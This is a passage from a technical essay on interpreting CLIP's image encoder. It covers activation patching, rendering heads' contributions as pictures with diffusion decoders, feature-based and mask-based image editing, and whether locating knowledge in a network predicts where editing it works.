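Patching can have the same problem. When researchers copy a head's "cat" output into the dog run, later heads can still collect "dog" from the image patches and partly restore the score. A small effect from one head is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. Patching several heads together reduces the risk. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* illustrates how testing combinations can add information. Removing any one of its selected heads improved CLIP's image retrieval, and removing them all improved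 it further.

Holding the later components at their original values avoids the problem, but anyone who plans to remove the head needs to know what the model loses when those components respond to the removal.

The table combines the three kinds of evidence for one feature at one site. "Readable" means a lens or probe finds the feature there above its baseline, "written" means the site makes a clear direct contribution to the score, and "causal" means patching changes the relevant contrast and passes the controls.

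| Readable | Written | Causal | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The site carries the feature to the output, and CLIP's answer depends on the site for these images. The feature may have formed earlier. |
| yes | yes | no | The site supplies the feature, but other components supply it too or make up for its loss. |
| yes | no | yes | The site affects the answer through later layers. Patching only the feature's direction would test whether they use the feature itself. |
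| yes | no | no | The information is present, with no evidence that CLIP uses it here. |
| no | yes | yes | The site writes the feature and affects the answer, although the readout misses the feature. Other content may obscure it. |
| no | yes | no | The site adds some of the feature, but the answer doesn't measurably depend on this share. |
| no | no | yes | The answer depends on the site, but what it carries is unknown. It may hold an ingredient such as fur, or direct the attention of later heads. |
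| no | no | no | These tests found no sign of the feature. A better readout or a larger group of sites might. |

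## Rendering internal states as pictures

Activation patching can show that CLIP's answer depends on a site, but not what information the site carries. Most methods for describing that information choose from a list of texts, so they can only return descriptions on the list. If a head writes something like "short-haired brown dog seen from the side against a bright sky", the closest match may be only "A photo of a dog." Some image generators accept CLIP embeddings as input, so one can feed them an intermediate state instead and look at the resulting picture.

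### Turning an embedding back into an image

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues trained such a generator, which they call a decoder, in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, while the embedding steers each step towards a matching image. The embedding doesn't determine every pixel, so a different random start (seed) gives a different picture. They use this variation to study CLIP. The embedding probably contains whatever stays the same across the pictures, but not what changes. When they encoded and decoded a surrealist painting with a clock in it, the clock and the style stayed the same while smaller details varied.

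The pictures can disagree with the text scores. For an apple with the word "iPod" attached to it, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith", but the decoder still drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding evidently contained information about the apple that CLIP's top label missed. But someone who saw only the renderings would probably not have guessed that label, so a rendering doesn't show which information CLIP uses to choose one.

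### Diffusion Lens

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, applied the idea to intermediate layers. They studied the text encoders of text-to-image systems, where the generator normally receives the encoder's final vectors for all the tokens of the prompt. They gave it the vectors from an earlier layer instead:

picture after layer k = D(LN(hₖ))

Here hₖ denotes all the token vectors after layer k, LN the encoder's final normalisation, and D the generator. The method needs no training. The pictures were meaningless without the normalisation.

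People and GPT-4V answered roughly 66,560 questions about the resulting pictures, such as whether a given object was present. In the Deep Floyd system, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. The picture for "A cow" was complete by layer 8, while the one for "A pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at the last layer. Later layers sometimes lost information. When the final picture for a fairly simple prompt was wrong, an earlier layer had given a correct one in about 80% of cases.

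None of this locates anything in CLIP's image encoder, and *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, still describes Diffusion Lens as a method for text encoders. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to images. It used CLIP ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 layers of 16 heads each, because that is the image encoder of the Kandinsky 2.2 generator. (Daujotas also rendered his edited embeddings with Kandinsky.) The decoder has to match the encoder, so a version described in *Kandinsky* (2023), which was trained on embeddings from ViT-L/14, could not be expected to render the states of ViT-bigG/14.

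Kandinsky's decoder expects a finished image embedding, so the class token has to pass through P as well:

picture after layer k = D(P · LN(zₖ))

The decoder then receives the same lens readout rₖ that one would otherwise compare with texts, so the directions that P discards don't affect the picture either.

Takatsuki and colleagues tried this on eight ImageNet photographs, and the renderings began to resemble the input only around layer 30. The researchers contrast this with text encoders, where the pictures make sense from the start, and suggest that the difference comes from the nature of images and text. A more specific explanation is that a text encoder's tokens identify their words before the first layer, whereas CLIP's class token has to gather all its information about the image from the patches.

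An illegible picture at layer 20 is as ambiguous as a low text score there, because much of the information about the dog is probably still in the patch tokens. Takatsuki and colleagues leave rendering those tokens to future work.

### From layers to single heads

Toker and colleagues suggested that their lens could also display single heads and MLPs. This mostly failed with CLIP's image encoder. Takatsuki and colleagues rendered each head's output separately and ranked the heads by the CLIP similarity between the resulting picture and the input photograph. One head in the last layer, L47H14, produced something like a snake, which they count as meaningful. Many of the other heads produced pictures that resembled one another but not the input.

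One likely reason is that the part of a head's output that is common to all photographs hides the rest. The final normalisation also scales up the head's small output as if it were a complete class token, so the decoder receives a vector unlike any it was trained on.

Their remedy is the Diffusion Steering Lens (DSL). For one head, it works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the encoder and save the head's output x.
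2. Run an image of pure Gaussian noise through the encoder. Save the same head's output x*, and the outputs of all later heads and MLPs.
3. In the noise run, replace the head's output with x_new = x* + α · (x − x*), where α = 100.
4. Let the run continue, but replace the output of every later head and MLP with its saved value from the noise run.
5. Pass the final embedding to the decoder.

Step 4 stops later layers from reacting to the change, so the picture shows only the head's direct contribution.

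These steps come down to one addition. Every term in the class token's sum keeps its value from the noise run except the steered one. With z* for the final class token of that run,

picture = D(P · LN(z* + 100 · (x − x*)))

The formula also suggests why α has to be large. Suppose x − x* has length 1, z* has length 50, and the two are perpendicular. With α = 1, the sum's cosine similarity with the head's contribution is only 0.02, so the decoder mostly renders noise. The similarity rises to 0.20 with α = 10 and 0.89 with α = 100. This fits what Takatsuki and colleagues reported: low values gave noisy pictures, and values above 10 gave stable ones.

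As α grows, z* matters less, and the result approaches D(P · LN(x − x*)), which is Diffusion Lens with a baseline subtracted from the head's output. Much of DSL's improvement may therefore come from the subtraction. Rendering x − x* directly would be an easy way to test this.

Steering this strongly hides how much a head writes. In the example, a head that writes ten times as much would have a cosine similarity of nearly 1.00 instead of 0.89, but the two pictures could look equally vivid. DSL shows the direction of a contribution, so readers need the ordinary contribution scores to find its size.

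The noise image is a questionable baseline too. Subtracting it leaves everything that distinguishes a photograph from static, including a lot that has nothing to do with dogs. Subtracting an average over many photographs would remove more of this unrelated material. For a specific question, the edited copy from activation patching, with a cat in the dog's place, would be better still, since x − x* would then contain only what the head writes differently for the two animals.

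### Two ablation tests

With DSL, the best-matching heads gave pictures closer to the input, and some of these heads were in earlier layers, such as L36H4. These are the top six of 768 heads, so a few good matches are to be expected. But Diffusion Lens did worse, even though its heads were selected the same way.

Takatsuki and colleagues first tested whether heads whose pictures look more like the input also matter more to the output. They ablated heads and measured how far CLIP's embedding moved from the original. With DSL, ablating heads whose pictures looked more like the input tended to move the embedding farther. The relation was weaker with Diffusion Lens.

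Ablating some heads whose pictures closely resembled the photograph did little damage. Takatsuki and colleagues attribute this to self-repair. Two other explanations are possible because of how DSL works. The head may write very little, which the factor of 100 conceals. Or it may write almost exactly in the direction of the final embedding. Its picture would then closely resemble the photograph, but removing its direct contribution would mainly shorten the embedding and hardly change the cosine similarity.

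The second test is more demanding because it checks whether the pictures identify particular content. Takatsuki and colleagues pasted a flower over each photograph and rendered the heads with DSL. They then used LLaVA-NeXT to classify whether the main subject of each picture was a clearly visible flower. Starting from the last layer, they ablated the heads whose pictures met this criterion one after another and tracked whether CLIP's embedding moved back towards that of the photograph without the flower.

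They compared this with two other ways of choosing heads:

- Random choice. In each layer, ablate the same number of heads, drawn from those with a "no". They repeated this 50 times.
- A search modelled on ACDC, an algorithm for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. It ablates a head if doing so brings the embedding closer to that of the original photograph, within a set threshold.

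The heads chosen from their pictures did consistently better than the random ones and almost as well as those found by the search. Results were similar for overlays of a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence. Takatsuki and colleagues treat the search as the theoretical optimum, though it judges heads one at a time and so can miss good combinations. It is still hard to match because it uses the embedding of the clean photograph, while choosing heads by asking about flowers does not.

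This is good evidence that the pictures carry information about what heads write, but it doesn't show that pictures are better than words. One could also rank the heads by their direct contribution to "A photo of a flower," which needs no decoder or second model, or use text labels for heads like those of Gandelsman and colleagues. Takatsuki and colleagues say that agreement with such methods still needs to be checked. The test also uses an overlay with an obvious one-word name, which is where a list of texts works best. Pictures should have the greatest advantage for features without a good name, which the test doesn't cover.

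Both tests measure success in CLIP's embedding. An embedding that has moved closer to the clean photograph's has probably lost some of the flower, but a picture generated from it might still contain petals or lack part of the original scene, and the measurements would not show either problem.

### What the decoder adds

A diffusion decoder always draws a picture, usually a plausible one, whereas a text score can be low for every text on the list. Ramesh and colleagues reduced CLIP embeddings to their 20 main directions of variation and still got a complete scene. In one example, those directions seemed to specify food and perhaps a container. The tomatoes and the bottle in the original reappeared only when they restored more directions. The decoder had filled in the rest of the earlier pictures from what it had learned about photographs.

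In *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion*, Dell'Erba and Bagdanov (2025) used this same encoder and decoder. They searched for embeddings that match a prompt and had Kandinsky 2.2 draw them. When they pulled these embeddings too strongly towards the average of a photo collection, Kandinsky drew a generic room whatever the prompt. They think the room represents that average. A head's rendering may therefore show a room even if the head wrote nothing about rooms.

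The image generator's settings also affect the pictures. Kandinsky takes a second, "negative" embedding and pushes the image away from it. When Dell'Erba and Bagdanov set this vector to zero, their pictures had a strong violet cast, which disappeared when they generated the negative embedding another way. Someone studying colour heads could mistake such a cast for a finding about the heads.

Errors in arrangement are harder to trace to either the embedding or the decoder. Ramesh and colleagues found that their decoder often mixed up which object had which colour. They suspect that CLIP's embedding does not record the pairing, but the decoder could also be at fault. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses similar renderings to illustrate why CLIP misjudges certain pictures, and errors in those renderings could also come from the decoder.

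A few controls would help. Rendering z* by itself, and the average embedding of many photographs, shows what the decoder produces when the input specifies little. Rendering with several seeds shows which details are stable, although a stable detail, like the room, can also be a default of the decoder. One can also run the rendering back through CLIP and compare the result with the original embedding. If the two are far apart, the picture represents the state poorly.

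### Decoders trained on internal states

Kandinsky's decoder was trained only on finished embeddings, which limits its use on early layers. Another approach is to train a decoder on the internal states themselves. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) did this in *FeatInv* for three ImageNet classifiers, none of them CLIP. They gave a diffusion model either the classifier's last grid of features, which keeps track of position, or the average over the grid. The table gives the share of 10,000 reconstructions that had the same top class as the original photograph when run through the classifier.

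| Classifier | Full grid | Average only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

Neukirch and colleagues call the reconstructions from averages unreliable for studying a model's structure. CLIP's class token is also a single vector, so it may contain little information about where things are in the image. But I wouldn't apply the low percentages to Kandinsky, whose decoder was designed for single embeddings.

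Their steering experiments are more relevant to DSL. To display a concept, they reduced it to a quarter of its strength, rendered the features before and after with the same seed, and marked the pixels that changed. Reducing a concept worked better than amplifying it, perhaps because amplified features are stronger than any the decoder was trained on. In DSL, the final normalisation returns the steered state to an ordinary scale, but the state can still point in a direction that no photograph would produce. Rendering the full embedding with and without a head's contribution would avoid the factor of 100, though the difference for one head among 768 might be too small to see.

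The drawback is that each model and layer needs its own decoder, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two GPUs. A trained decoder may also produce an image of a dog before the encoder has detected one, for the same reason that a tuned lens can return a concept too early.

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used a simpler network with less room to invent details. They trained it on 115,000 photographs to rebuild the pixels from an encoder's final patch features, with squared pixel error as the only penalty. When the features lack a detail, a blur usually minimises this error, and it is easier to recognise as missing information than a sharp but invented object.

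One study trained a network to reconstruct images from the features of SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, and of SigLIP2, which has nearly the same design but is also trained on captioning and on predicting hidden parts of the image. SigLIP2's features gave clearly better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested. Training only to match images with texts apparently leads an encoder to preserve less visual detail. Training the same kind of network on CLIP's patch tokens at each layer could show which layers keep the dog's outline and colour. The test would include the layers where Kandinsky's renderings of the class token are still illegible.

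## Using the location to guide an image edit

Kandinsky can generate an image from any CLIP embedding, including an altered one, so Daujotas's edits in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* didn't need the feature's location. Lenses can improve on those edits only if the edits have a weakness that knowing the location would fix.

### Editing the whole embedding

Daujotas's autoencoder rebuilds an embedding v as a constant b plus feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation aᵢ. This reconstruction explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings, but pictures made from it often looked worse. He therefore computed the reconstruction error e and added it back after changing a feature. If feature j goes from aⱼ to a′ⱼ, the edited embedding is

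v′ = b + Σ aᵢ dᵢ + (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) dⱼ + e = v + (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) dⱼ

The reconstruction and its error add up to the original embedding v, so the edit only adds a multiple of one direction to v. Errors in the reconstruction cancel out, but a badly learned direction would still make the edit worse.

To preview one of the roughly 58,000 features that fired, Daujotas set it to 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset, applied it to a standard template and had Kandinsky 2.2 draw the picture. A reviewer rated 200 randomly chosen previews and found that 88% clearly showed the change. Some features, including those for text and fine compression artefacts, barely changed the template. The automatic labels were less reliable. The reviewer rated 63% of a sample of 200 as good or great.

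These ratings measure whether the intended change is visible but not what else changed. In informal tests, users could move a subject from one photo to another, change the time of day, or stack hundreds of edits. One commenter who tried the tool found that strong edits quickly led to pictures the generator couldn't draw well.

Removing a concept is probably harder than adding one, because several active features usually encode similar things. Daujotas found that he could add a concept by raising just one of these features far above its normal value, but setting one "dog" feature to zero may leave the other dog features in place. In August 2024 he trained a second autoencoder, with 81,920 features, on 5 million embeddings from LAION-2B. This time he clustered each image's active features by direction and changed each cluster as a unit. When he lowered the features for a subject such as an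 animal, the animal shrank until it disappeared from the picture.

As the shrinking animal shows, Kandinsky generates a new picture for every setting, whereas someone removing a dog from a photograph wants the beach to stay the same. The embedding is one vector of 1,280 numbers for the whole image, with no coordinates, and the decoder uses it everywhere in the picture. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the embedding can't determine them all, so Kandinsky would draw a different dog on a different beach even without an edit.

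The right baseline for seeing what the edit changed is a rendering of the unedited embedding from the same seed. The two renderings may look alike, but details such as the sky aren't guaranteed to match. The edit can't change only one of two dogs, because v has no separate entry for each.

### Repainting only the patches behind the feature

Knowing which patches supply the feature would allow a different edit, one that changes the photograph and leaves the embedding alone. It needs an inpainting model, a generator that repaints a marked region and fits it to the surrounding pixels. Together with a contribution map, this gives the following procedure:

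1. Encode the photograph x. Record the target feature's pre-activation uⱼ(x) and the activations of all the other features.
2. Split the pre-activation into patch contributions, and subtract their averages over many photographs.
3. Mark the patches with the highest values and extend the marked area by one patch in every direction. This is the mask.
4. Have the inpainting model repaint the mask, with a prompt for what should be there instead, such as "empty sand".
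5. Copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask.
6. Encode the new picture x′ and compare it with the original.

The comparison needs an acceptance test, preferably one chosen before looking at the result. For the target feature, one can compute

drop = (uⱼ(x) − uⱼ(x′)) / (uⱼ(x) − ūⱼ)

where ūⱼ is the feature's average pre-activation on suitable photographs without it, in this case empty beaches. A drop of 1 means that the new picture scores like an empty beach. For the other features, one can compute

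side effect = Σ |aᵢ(x′) − aᵢ(x)| / Σ aᵢ(x)

Both sums exclude the target and the features that should change with it, such as "spaniel" and "wet fur". The user should list these exclusions before repainting, because any side effect is easy to explain away afterwards.

Suppose our photograph of the dog on the beach is 1,792 pixels wide and high. ViT-L/14 splits it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each covering 112 by 112 of the original pixels. The dog covers 30 patches. The map marks 20 of them, plus three patches of sand next to the dog and one of sky. It misses the tail and hind legs, which contribute little to the feature. The table gives invented results for five edits. The last column is the average change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, outside the area that each edit repaints. The Kandinsky edit redraws everything, so its figure is for the area that the first edit does not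 repaint.

| Edit | Drop in "dog" | Side effect | Pixel change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint the map's patches, extended by one patch | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Repaint the map's patches only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Repaint a hand-drawn outline of the dog | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Repaint an equally large area of sand | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Lower "dog" in the embedding, draw with Kandinsky | 0.90 | 0.31 | 43 |

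The second edit leaves a tail and two legs on the beach, and CLIP still detects a dog in them. A map can correctly show what CLIP used and still make a poor mask. Extending the mask helps here, but it also adds the patches around the stray sky patch, so the edit repaints them unnecessarily.

The zeros in the last column follow from step 5, so they aren't evidence that the mask is good. A person still has to check the image for seams and for shadows whose objects are gone. The fourth edit controls for the effect of repainting itself, since repainting any area could affect CLIP slightly.

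In this example the hand-drawn outline does slightly better than CLIP's map. This is to be expected for a dog, because people can see where it is and an ordinary segmentation model can outline it to within a few pixels, whereas the map is accurate only to the nearest patch. The map is more useful when the user doesn't know what makes the feature fire. For example, Han and colleagues traced the "despair" feature from a patch of bare floor to spilled pills. A mask over the floor would leave the pills, but a mask from the tracing would cover them, and the edit would be based on the diagnosis, as Daujotas hoped.

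The logit lens is the least useful part of this procedure because it shows the layer at which the class token decodes to "dog", but not which pixels are responsible. Splitting the feature's pre-activation by attention head is more useful, since one can leave out heads that contribute the same amount on every photograph and map only those that account for the feature's activation on the photograph being edited.

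The mask for the edit comes from the patch map, which will cause most of the errors. In crowded scenes, TraceCLIP's last-layer contributions pointed to the right object only about two-thirds of the time. A patch of sky may hold information about the whole image, including a dog elsewhere in it. If the map selects that patch for "dog", repainting it changes the sky and leaves the dog as it was. A token's effect on CLIP's score also had a correlation of only 0.062 with its overlap with the target, which suggests a similar problem, although the overlap measure was a poor one.

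Activation patching can test the mask before any repainting, but repainting is also a test, because it intervenes on the pixels. If repainting the masked area causes a large drop and repainting the control area causes a small one, CLIP's output depended on what was in the masked area. Renderings of single heads may help to name a feature that has no obvious name. Removing heads does not edit a photograph. In the overlay test, it moved CLIP's embedding towards that of the clean photograph, but the flower stayed in the pixels.

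Golovanevsky and colleagues repainted photographs for the opposite purpose of finding out which parts of a model mattered. Artefacts like the extra fingers in some of their images could also change CLIP's features, and those changes could be counted as a side effect of the mask even when the mask is good.

Some features have no obvious region to repaint, such as Daujotas's features for the time of day and for there being two of something. If the map for "two" marks both dogs in a photograph, repainting everything it marks removes both, so the user has to choose which dog to remove without help from the map. The map for the time of day might cover the whole photograph, in which case it makes more sense to regenerate the picture from an edited embedding. A feature that isn't in the photograph yet has no map, so a user who wants to add a parasol has to choose where to put it.

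The acceptance test can also pass a failed edit. Inpainting models give a different result for each seed, so a user who makes fifty versions and keeps the one with the largest drop may select a picture in which the dog is still visible but CLIP fails to detect it. A second encoder or a person should check the selected picture.

### Features that already have positions

Another option is to look for the feature inside an image generator, where it comes with a usable position. A generator has to turn its internal grid into pixels, and what it computes for the upper left of the grid mostly ends up in the upper left of the picture. CLIP's training doesn't require its patch tokens to match positions in the image this way.

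In *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, an image generator that needs only one to four denoising steps, using data produced from 1.5 million captions. Raising or lowering a feature during generation changes the picture. The researchers hypothesise that one early block determines what the picture shows, a later one adds details, and another sets colours and textures. When they generated pictures from an empty prompt with a single feature switched on, features from the early block produced recognisable scenes, while those from the colour block produced something like textures.

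The block where a feature is located also matters. One would choose a feature in the early block to change what is in the picture and a feature in the colour block to change its texture. RIEBench, a benchmark from the same work, copies features from one generation into another and records which block matters most for each kind of edit. The features carried over to the slower SDXL base model without further training.

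Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes a painting tool built on the same early block. Goodfire is an interpretability company. At that block, the generator divides the picture into 16 by 16 patches, and the company's autoencoder describes each patch with 10,240 features, of which about ten are active on average. That is too fine for a user, so the tool groups the features of each picture into a handful of "factors", usually between three and eight. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of patches by features as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

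activity (256 × 10,240) ≈ strength (256 × n) · content (n × 10,240)

The strength table records how much of each factor is in each patch, and the content table records which features make up a factor. Painting a dog sets the strength of the dog factor in the chosen patches, dragging it moves those values, and erasing it sets them to zero. Changing the content table turns a sailing boat into a ship with large sails.

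A factor can work better than its strongest feature alone. Painting with a "cat head" factor produced a cat's head, while painting with only that factor's strongest feature produced an odd creature. This fits Daujotas's decision to group features.

A feature painted in one spot can change other parts of the picture. When Goodfire painted a "fighting" feature between two animals, they turned to face each other and bared their teeth. Later attention layers carry information from the painted patches to the rest of the picture and change it. This is desirable in a painting tool, but such an edit would fail an acceptance test that requires everything outside the mask to stay the same. Goodfire shows examples but doesn't measure how much the rest of the picture changes.

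Removing features seems to work less well than adding them. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on FLUX.1, a transformer generator with 12 billion parameters, and added features in chosen areas of the image. The effect often matched the pictures that activate the feature most strongly, but only if the prompt already suggested that effect. An anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature worked in some cases, but it could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts. Steering at every denoising step left visible artefacts, so they steered at only the first five of seven steps.

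Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature has little effect in a late layer if it is unrelated to what the earlier layers have already set up. If that is right, the best layer for removing the dog is one before the generator's output is already set to include a dog, regardless of which layer makes the dog easiest to read.

All three projects edit pictures as the generator produces them. To edit a real photograph, a user would first have to find internal states of the generator that reproduce it. Any error in that step changes the whole picture, much as passing a picture through CLIP's embedding does.

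### Changing the description instead of the picture

Some published edits look as if they replace an object in a photograph but leave the photograph alone. In September 2026, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* reported concept swaps in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The method derives a direction for each word from the weights of the model's text-reading heads. With r for the direction of the word to remove, n for the new word's direction and z for the state of an image token, the edit is

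λ = (z · r) / ‖r‖²

z′ = z − λ r + α λ n

The method makes this change at every image token and layer. It needs no mask, because λ is close to zero wherever the old concept is absent, which leaves those tokens almost unchanged.

After a swap from "ant" to "iPod", the model described a photograph of an ant as an iPod resting on a green plant stem. The iPod kept the ant's glossy, reddish-brown surface. After a swap from "tractor" to "revolver", the model could still detect wheels, a licence plate and a driver, and described a surreal revolver modified to look like a car. Another language model judged the captions for 256 ImageNet photographs. The swaps worked best with α above 1, when the new concept was stronger than the old one had been.

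The photographs still show an ant and a tractor. The experiment is good evidence that the model's captions depend on these directions. For image editing, it suggests only that one could apply the same formula to a generator's patch states. The leftover wheels also suggest that such an edit might go wrong, because swapping one concept leaves in place everything the object's name doesn't cover.

### Whether the location predicts where to edit

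Researchers have tested the link between locating and editing most directly on another kind of edit, which changes a model's weights and so its behavior from then on. For example, a company may want its image generator to stop imitating a living artist. One seemingly obvious way to do this is to find the weights that hold the artist's style and change them.

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Basu, Zhao and colleagues located knowledge in Stable Diffusion to guide image edits. In this model, a CLIP text encoder processes the prompt and a network called a U-Net generates the picture. They used causal tracing, which is activation patching with a noisy corrupted run. They added noise to the words for an artist or object, then tested whether patching in clean activations made the picture match the caption again. Many layers in the U-Net could restore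 the picture, and these layers differed between style, objects, colour and action. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer could restore it, at the last token of the subject's name.

They then changed that layer's output matrix W by choosing the matrix that minimises

Σ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

Here kᵢ is the vector that the layer's attention computes for the old phrase, vᵢ is the output of the original matrix W′ for the replacement, and λ controls how far W may move from W′. Computing the solution takes less than a second. Updating an outdated fact about who is president of the United States lowered the pictures' similarity to the old answer from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised their similarity to the new one from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of update in layers 1 to 11 did not produce the intended changes.

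That comparison is the best evidence for locating first, because the edit worked at the located layer and failed at all the others. The likely reason is specific to this encoder. From the first layer on, information about the artist spreads to later words in the prompt, and the U-Net receives the vectors for all the words, so editing one word after that leaves the information in the others. If this explanation is right, causal tracing found the last point at which the information was still in one place.

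CLIP's image encoder does the reverse, starting with evidence of the dog spread over dozens of patches and combining it in the class token at the end. The analogous single place to edit would be the final embedding, where Daujotas was already working.

The finding also didn't generalise to newer generators. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single causal state in the text encoders of SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They replaced causal tracing with LocoGen. The U-Net receives the prompt through its cross-attention layers, and LocoGen gives a few neighbouring ones a different prompt from the rest, then checks whether the artist's style disappears. In SD-XL, three of the 70 layers controlled style, and five others controlled objects. Editing the weights of the layers found this way worked in most of the models. In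 DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the American president.

LocoGen's locations probably help because the search resembles the edit. The search changes the input a layer receives from the prompt, and the edit changes the matrices the layer applies to that input.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found no link between where a fact was located in the language model GPT-J and where editing it worked best. They traced 652 facts, such as the country a city is in, to the model's MLP layers. They then overwrote each fact at several layers with ROME, a method that rewrites one matrix in an MLP, and compared the success of each edit with the strength of the tracing at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer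 explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and another model. These tests matter because ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, and a correlation is bound to be small when almost every edit succeeds. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy question. Across all variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The link was clearest in the noisy-question variant, the one most like causal tracing itself.

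Causal tracing shows where a fact passes through the model, but an edit elsewhere can override that fact because every layer adds to the same running sum. They therefore don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They tested only simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for more complex facts or larger models.

It has held up in part. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made the comparison in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream kept working well past the layers that tracing identified. Three methods of locating the facts agreed in both models, so poor tracing doesn't explain the difference. These correlations are across layers, so they don't contradict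 the −0.13, which is across facts within one layer.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*. For each block of a generator, they measured how much the attention step adds to the image tokens from a word such as "Batman", which is similar to measuring a direct contribution in CLIP. They then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt. In PixArt-α, doing this to four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists, though Van Gogh's style required around 12. They report that fine-tuning only the located blocks preserved unrelated content better than fine-tuning all of them. That comparison alone can't show that the location was right, since changing any small set of blocks should disturb less than changing the whole model. Animals were among the hardest things to locate in FLUX, where the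 information was spread over many blocks, which is discouraging for editing them.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that a feature is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 attention heads that a probe had linked to truthfulness, out of 1,024 in a language model. Editing these heads with a standard steering method made the model more truthful, while editing random heads usually did nothing. They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads did as well as the located ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the heads throughout the model. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

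This also weakens the layer comparison in the 2023 paper by Basu and colleagues. Editing with a single formula failed at layers 1 to 11, but an edit optimised for layer 5 might have worked.

An edit can succeed without changing what the model stores. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME-like edits mostly stop the model from retrieving the old fact. Switching off one small set of weights brought the old answer back in over 70% of edits that the researchers had not used to find those weights. When they blocked the same mechanism during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

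How far these results apply to CLIP depends on what one edits. Inside the encoder, edits at different layers can have the same effect, as in GPT-J. A user who wants to suppress "dog" in the embedding may do equally well at a layer that contributes little to it, so trying several layers is better than relying on the map. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed misleading features, they tried several layers, and the best layer ranged from 2 to 9.

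A location in the photograph constrains the edit far more than a location in the network does, because pixels can't substitute for one another. Repainting the sky won't remove a dog from the sand. The edit depends on the dog's outline, though, and CLIP's contributions are only an indirect guide to it.

Hase and colleagues' design would suit a test of the mask-and-repaint procedure. The test would repaint several regions of each photograph, one at a time, and record how much of the dog each region covers, how much it contributes to the feature, and how far the feature drops after repainting. If the contributions predict the drop better than the covered area does, CLIP's map is worth using as a mask. If they improve the prediction as little as tracing did in GPT-J, an ordinary outline of the dog is enough.
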